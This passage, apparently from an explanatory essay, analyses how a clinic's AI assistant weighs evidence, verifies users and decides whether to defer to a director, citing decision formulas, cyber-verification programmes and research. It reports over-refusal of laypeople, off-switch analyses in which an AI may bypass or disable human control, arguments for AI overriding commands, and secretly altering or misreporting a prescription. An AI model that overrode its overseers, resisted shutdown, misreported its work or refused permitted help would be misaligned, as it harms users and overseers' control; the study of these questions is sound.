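| Model | Privacy without harness | Privacy before final check | Privacy after final check | Authorised users served without harness | Authorised users served with harness |
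|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 | 93.2 | 100 | 59.7 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 71.5 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 93.9 | 100 | 69.7 | 99.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 | 98.9 | 100 | 25.7 | 58.9 |

The perfect privacy scores are less impressive than they look because the ComplianceChecker and the benchmark both detect leaks by searching each reply for the secret text. The system therefore blocks everything that would lower its score, but a leak in different words could escape both searches. Before the final check, privacy was about the same as without the harness.

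The improvement for authorised users is more convincing. When a user's permission is already established, the Worker doesn't need to guess whether a request is an attack, so it can refuse less often.

The harness also helped when instructions conflicted. Accuracy at meeting the highest-ranking users' requirements rose from 87.0% to 97.4% for DeepSeek and from 30.9% to 78.1% for GPT-4.1 nano. The system could run the benchmark's own checks on a draft and ask for corrections, but this accounts for only 4.8 points of DeepSeek's gain and 6.5 points of GPT-4.1 nano's.

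Fan and colleagues simulated all the users and gave the system the correct permissions. A clinic would have to keep its own list accurate and make sure nobody else was using the director's account.

### Extra accounts and saved-up trust

Giving each employee one login stops most staff from voting twice, but an assistant that takes reports from the public has no such protection. Starting new accounts with a weight of zero helps only briefly, because under the uniform prior an account that answers three easy questions correctly gets a weight of 1.39. Two such accounts have a combined weight of 2.77, enough to outvote the pharmacist, whose weight is 2.20.

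An assistant that treats accounts as a single voice when they always agree can be fooled, because a careful cheat would make them disagree on minor questions. Honest experts also agree often. For example, two independent pharmacists who are each right 90% of the time give the same answer to 82% of yes-or-no questions.

Hedge handles extra accounts better than a simple vote does, because it keeps reducing the weight of accounts that make mistakes. Adding nine accounts to a group of three raises the limit on its regret over 100 questions from 7.4 to 11.1. This is reassuring when all mistakes are about equally serious, but one dangerous error could matter more than the other 99 answers combined.

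Someone could build up trust on routine questions and then use it on a dangerous one. Fifty correct answers about common drugs give a person a weight of 3.93. If the policy caps reliability at 95%, the weight is still 2.94, more than the pharmacist's. Keeping separate records for routine and high-stakes questions prevents those fifty answers from counting towards the dangerous one.

But serious questions are rare, so even an honest expert would build up a record slowly. For these questions, the clinic would have to rely more on qualifications, so it would need to check them. A cheat who is willing to wait could also answer several serious questions honestly before lying.

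Capping each person's weight doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the clinic's group of three, the pharmacist's two colleagues have a combined weight of 0.81. If the cap is higher than that, the pharmacist still decides alone, and if it is lower, the group decides by majority vote, which is less accurate than following the pharmacist.

For a serious decision, the assistant can instead ask for confirmation through a second channel, such as a call to the phone number in the pharmacist's staff record. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten messages under the pharmacist's name comes from an impostor, and that a call confirms 80% of genuine messages and 5% of fake ones. A confirmation then lowers the chance of an impostor from 10% to 0.7%, while a failure to confirm raises it to 35%.

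Even after a failed confirmation, the message is probably genuine, so the assistant should wait instead of accusing anyone. The check would delay about 27% of messages, which is too many for routine work but may be acceptable before an irreversible action. Calling the pharmacist also won't reveal whether the real pharmacist is lying.

### Verified access for professionals

AI companies face a similar problem with cybersecurity. A request to exploit a software flaw may be worded the same whether it comes from someone hired to fix the flaw or from a criminal. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as moving from restricting what its models do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the company wanted to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, to avoid deciding arbitrarily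 who gets access. It planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access, while OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two.

| Level | What the company checks | What it unlocks | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Photo ID for individuals; registration and account security for organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking for flaws | Users on the free plan |
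| Anthropic, Red Team | Also evidence of security work, such as certifications or test reports | Authorised attacks to test systems | Individuals and organisations on Team plans |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Also authority to test critical systems, reviewed with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids | Individuals and organisations on Team plans |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Identity, intended use and account security | Fewer refusals on some models | Under-18s and people in unsupported regions |
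| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | The organisation and its security work | Fewer refusals on more models, and specialised cyber models | Individuals, with a few exceptions |

According to Biometric Update, OpenAI verifies individuals by using the company Persona to check a government ID, along with other signals such as the condition of the person's device. Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key. The key makes it harder for someone else to take over a verified account.

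None of this guarantees honesty, so Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data and monitor for misuse. It also forbids some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Both programmes determine which requests a model will refuse, but they don't measure how often a verified researcher is right.

Permissions can also cover more people than were verified. On Anthropic's Team plans, approved access applies to every user, while Enterprise customers can assign it by role. If a clinic verified its pharmacist under a scheme like the Team plan, its receptionist would get the same access.

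Some capable people will fail these checks. An independent researcher may lack the right ID or live in an unsupported region, and a new security company may have no certified testers. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some people's access after an error in its verification process and asked them to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would regain it.

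### People without papers

Suppose helping an impostor is *c* times as bad as refusing a genuine person, and the person's claim is true with probability *p*. The expected cost of helping is *c*(1 − *p*) and the expected cost of refusing is *p*, so the assistant should help when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

If helping an impostor is 20 times as bad as refusing an honest person, the assistant needs to be more than 95% sure that the claim is true before it helps. If helping an impostor is a tenth as bad, about 9% is enough. An assistant that demanded the same proof for every request would therefore refuse many honest people whose requests carry little risk.

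Such refusals can harm people who ask medical questions. *IatroBench* (2026) found that the same model would give a doctor a schedule for gradually stopping a drug but refuse to give it to a patient. When helping conflicted with their safety training, models provided the needed guidance to laypeople 13.1 percentage points less often than to physicians. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) notes that the people in these scenarios had already tried the ordinary ways of getting help or couldn't use them. Physicians judged the refusals harmful, while an automated evaluator rated nearly three quarters of them harmless.

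In this test, the models' only evidence that a user was a physician was the user's own claim. If a model gives advice only to users who say they are doctors, a patient can get it by lying. Models also differ in how they respond to such claims. In *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), which tested questions related to eating disorders, claims of professional authority made some models more accommodating and others more restrictive.

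False titles can also mislead a model about the facts. In *ROUNDS* (2026), the models averaged 34.1% accuracy on one set of medical cases when a clinician suggested a wrong diagnosis and 61.0% when a layperson suggested the same one.

Suppose a temporary pharmacist arrives at the clinic before getting a login. They tell the assistant that two drugs are unsafe together and ask for a patient's record. The assistant can check the warning in a reference work without knowing who sent it, and it can withhold the drugs in the meantime. Only the request for the record has to wait until the director confirms the pharmacist's identity.

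## What should the assistant do when the person in charge seems to be wrong?

After weighing the three reports, the clinic's assistant estimates an 80% chance that the two drugs are unsafe together. The director still thinks they are safe and orders the assistant to process the prescription.

Suppose, as before, that handing over an unsafe pair is ten times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, so the costs are 10 and 1. Processing the prescription then costs 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, while holding it back costs 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. More generally, if the pair is unsafe with probability *p*, harm costs *H* and a needless delay costs *D*, holding back is better when

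*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or *p* > *D*/(*D* + *H*).

With these values, the formula gives the earlier threshold of 1 in 11, or about 9%, so the assistant's estimate could be very inaccurate and still justify holding back.

### Who sets the costs?

The probability of danger is a question of pharmacology, but weighing harm against delay requires value judgments, and the director can make some of them, such as how much a longer queue matters to the clinic. These judgments can change a close decision. In the earlier case where only one pair in twenty is unsafe to begin with, the chance of danger after the three reports is 17%. Holding back is then better only if harm is at least 4.75 times as bad as a needless delay, so a director who put the ratio at 4 would have a coherent reason to go ahead.

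If the chance of harm is 80%, the order makes sense only if the director thinks a needless delay is more than four times as bad as harming a patient. Hardly anyone thinks that, so the director almost certainly holds a different belief about the drugs. The director's rank doesn't give the assistant a reason to share that belief.

The patient's consent also matters, since they would suffer the harm. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its models to behave, includes consent among the factors that affect how heavily a possible harm should count, along with its probability, severity and reversibility. A patient who understands the risk might accept it, but the director can't accept it on their behalf.

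### May the assistant act on its own estimate?

Even when holding back would lead to less expected harm, the assistant may not be entitled to make that decision. If it overrode the staff whenever it calculated that doing so was better, it would in effect be running the clinic.

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to raise concerns but leave the decision to the person in charge. According to the passages of OpenAI's Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should point out consequences a person may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection as a decision they have already made. It also shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the task. Askell and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a bug fixed in a way the model thinks is poor. The model can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug as asked, because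 the choice belongs to the user.

Handing over dangerous drugs is different, because someone else gets hurt. Askell and colleagues allow the model to refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, as a conscientious objector would. If the model refuses, the director can still process the prescription by hand, but would lose that choice if the model secretly changed the prescription or falsely reported that it had gone through.

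Some researchers want machines to refuse more often. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that AI teammates should selectively override commands that would lead to harm or failure. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) adds that a machine must be able to give considered reasons for refusing, and that because machines are sometimes wrong too, people should be able to override some refusals, but not all.

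Current models may be too obedient when rank is involved. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one language-model agent make unsafe requests of another. The second agent complied more often when the first had the higher status.

### Between obeying and refusing

The assistant has at least six options.

| Option | What the assistant does | When it makes sense |
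|---|---|---|
| Comply | Processes the prescription | The matter is the director's to decide and little can go wrong |
| Comply and warn | Processes it and reports the 80% estimate | The director can still stop it in time |
| Ask the expert | Asks the pharmacist what the danger is | The answer could change the decision |
| Refer it | Sends the dispute to someone with authority over both people | Each of them has some claim to decide |
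| Take a reversible step | Prepares the order but doesn't release it | Waiting costs little and the harm would be permanent |
| Decline | Refuses and explains why | Serious harm is likely and nobody has resolved the dispute |

A warning is a weak safeguard if the drugs are released anyway. Even if it changed the director's mind in time in half of cases, warning and then complying would still lead to an average loss of about 4.1, compared with 0.2 for holding back. Askell and colleagues point out that a model needn't behave as though it were the last line of defence. That is fair if a second pharmacist checks every order at the counter, but with these losses the check would have to catch more than 97.5% of unsafe pairs before processing became the better choice.

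The assistant needs someone to refer the dispute to. The clinic's director already outranks the pharmacist, so the policy would have to name somebody else, perhaps a doctor appointed by the owners. The clinic shouldn't leave the referral to the model's discretion. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites earlier work in which the rate at which models reported staged misconduct varied widely between model families.

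For the two drugs, the assistant should probably start by preparing the order, holding it and telling the director why. It can then find out more.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking takes up somebody's time. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) consider an assistant that is right with probability *p* and can either act or pass the decision to a person. If a mistake costs *M* and asking costs *A*, acting costs (1 − *p*)*M* on average, so the assistant should ask when

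*p* < 1 − *A*/*M*.

If a mistake costs four times as much as a question, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure.

This formula treats the person's answer as correct by definition. That works for questions about what the person wants, but not for whether two drugs are safe. If the person is right with probability *r* and the assistant adopts their answer, the threshold falls to *r* − *A*/*M*. Suppose a mistake is ten times as bad as asking a question. The assistant should then ask someone infallible whenever it is less than 90% sure, and ask a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time whenever it is less than 80% sure. It should ask the director about drugs only when it is less than 50% sure, which never happens on a yes-or-no question.

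The assistant can also add a new answer to the evidence it has, but the answer is useful only if it could change the decision. Suppose the clinic can phone a second pharmacist who judges independently and is also right 90% of the time. If this pharmacist says "safe", the chance of danger falls from 80% to 31%, still far above the 9% threshold. The assistant would hold the prescription whatever the answer, so this call alone isn't worth making. If a reference work that is right 99% of the time says "safe", the chance of danger falls to 4%. Consulting it lowers the expected loss from 0.20 to 0.08, so the assistant should look the drugs up if the burden of doing so is less than 0.12, or about an eighth of the harm of a needless delay.

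DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when eight language models act on their own predictions and when they hand the case to a person. The models predicted hotel cancellations, loan approvals, which comments people would call toxic and which films they would prefer. Each prompt included a simple rule and how often it was right. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its cases when the accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. For two other models the fitted figure was over 100%, so they would usually hand over a case even if their prediction was certain to be right.

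When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the models had to estimate their own accuracy. They were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points in some conditions and overestimated itself by as much as 27 in others. An overconfident assistant asks too rarely. If it overestimates its accuracy by ten points, a 75% threshold works like a 65% threshold.

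Telling the models the penalties for mistakes and questions helped most when they also had room to reason. The table shows the percentage of cases in which two of the models chose correctly between acting and asking when a mistake carried four times the penalty of a question.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| With the costs | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| With more reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
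| With both | 78.8 | 87.1 |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got better results still by fine-tuning Qwen on worked examples of how to take the accuracy from the prompt and calculate the expected cost. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which they had left out of the training. But when they removed the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84% because the model made one up. The training had taught it to do the calculation but not to judge its own reliability. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) has a model update its estimated chance of success as it works and pass the task to a stronger model when that looks worthwhile. The method's guarantee also depends on the estimate being calibrated.

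### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a well-known model of deference, developed to study whether an AI would let people turn it off. In the model, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has a plan worth *U* to the human, where *U* could be positive or negative. The robot can carry out the plan without permission, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

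If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the human allows the plan when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. The robot therefore has no reason to disable its off switch, however confident it is in its plan.

Real people make mistakes. Let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows a plan worth *U*, and suppose the robot's uncertainty about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Compared with the robot's best alternative, waiting is worth

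σ²E[π′(*U*)] − |μ|Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how much more readily the human allows better plans, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's own choice. The first term is the benefit of the human's judgment, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. If the human's choices have nothing to do with the plan's value, the slope is zero and waiting can't help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool.

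A similar calculation applies to the clinic's director. When only the pharmacist has spoken, the drugs are 90% likely to be unsafe. Holding the prescription then has an expected loss of 0.1. Leaving the decision to a director who judges independently and is right with probability *r* has an expected loss of 9.1(1 − *r*), which is 3.64 if *r* is 60%. The assistant does better by leaving the decision to the director only if the director is right about drugs more than 98.9% of the time.

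On opening hours, by contrast, the assistant is mostly unsure what the director wants, and nobody is a better judge of that than the director. The off-switch game is about this kind of uncertainty, so it gives a good reason to defer on goals and a much weaker one to defer on facts.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Overconfidence makes it hard to correct, and too much uncertainty keeps it from getting much done.

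Later work has relaxed the model's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, and the robot uses it to estimate what the human values. When the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

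*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) is closer to the clinic, because the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. A rational AI always defers to a better-informed human and never to a less-informed one. But the paper proves that giving the human more information can make the AI less willing to defer. Suppose a director who knows nothing about drugs approves every plan, so the assistant loses nothing by waiting for approval. The director then reads an alarming article and, though better informed than before, starts blocking some plans, including a few that the assistant has good evidence are safe. The assistant now has a reason to bypass the director.

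### Should robots be obedient?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that learns what a person wants from their orders. They assume that the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and that the person knows the weights but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best under that estimate, even if the latest order was for a different one.

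If an ideal robot of this kind has the right model of the person, it never does worse on average than a robot that obeys every order, and it does better whenever the person makes mistakes. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. It eventually gained more from working with people who made more mistakes, though it took longer to learn what they wanted.

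The result can reverse if the model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, the director might order the clinic to close at five on Thursdays because the landlord locks the building then. An assistant that considers only patients and wages will think the order is a mistake. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features was much less harmful, because it made the robot more obedient than necessary but still better than one that always obeyed.

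Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to choose the same action. With a good model, the actions should nearly always match, so if they often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this reduced the damage from missing features and did not reduce long-run performance when the model was complete. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of obedience until such models are more reliable.

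That advice is sound for opening hours, where the director may have reasons the assistant has never seen. It is less persuasive for the two drugs, because the assistant can be fairly sure that the director doesn't want to harm the patient. But the director may know something about this patient, such as that a specialist has had them on both drugs for years. The assistant should therefore ask for the director's reason, which it can check against the patient's record. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), which models when an assistant should override a leader's order, likewise stresses that the assistant needs to work out what the person knows and be open about why it intervenes.

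### Requests for caution and requests for permission

If the assistant receives an unverified message during this dispute, it can reasonably comply with "Hold that prescription" without knowing who sent it, but it should find out more before acting on "The check is done, release it".

Askell and colleagues make the same distinction. They want Claude to be more careful with instructions that unlock behaviour than with those that ask for restraint. In their example, the company running an app has allowed swearing, and a user's message includes text, supposedly from the company, that forbids it. Claude can stop swearing whether or not the company wrote the text, because it would also stop if the user asked.

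This makes sense because harm is worse than delay. If it is ten times as bad, the assistant should hold a prescription when the risk is above 9%, so it must be at least 91% sure that the drugs are safe before releasing them. For an ordinary pair of drugs with a 5% risk, a warning from someone who is right about two-thirds of the time is enough to justify a hold. If the risk is already 80%, only an assurance from someone who is right about 98% of the time would justify releasing the drugs. A hold is also easier to undo, since the clinic can release the drugs tomorrow but can't take them back once the patient has swallowed them.

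The asymmetry depends on these consequences, though. When withholding a drug that a patient relies on can do serious harm, "hold it" is no longer the cautious request. Askell and colleagues also say that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe.

Always complying with warnings also makes it easy for anyone to block work. Suppose someone flags every prescription as unsafe. Of every 100 prescriptions, the assistant would needlessly delay 95, for a loss of 95, to prevent five harms with a total loss of 50. The clinic would be better off with no warnings. Treating warnings as evidence solves this extreme case, because a person who flags everything provides no information, so the estimated risk stays at 5%.

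Someone who blocks prescriptions without good reason only some of the time is harder to stop. If there is a 20% chance that the pharmacist wants to leave early and will say "unsafe" regardless, their warning still raises the estimated risk from 5% to about 15%, so the assistant should hold the prescription. The clinic can limit the damage by putting a time limit on holds. If each day of needless delay does 1 unit of harm, a 15% risk justifies waiting less than two days for a proper check, while an 80% risk justifies waiting up to 40. The clinic can also record who asked for each hold and how often the drugs turned out to be safe.

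Finally, a request can sound cautious and still remove a safeguard. If someone tells the assistant, "Don't show this one to the pharmacist, it's confidential," complying would increase privacy but also hide it from the person most likely to spot a dangerous drug combination. The assistant should treat the message as a request to lift a safeguard and check that the sender has the authority to make it.
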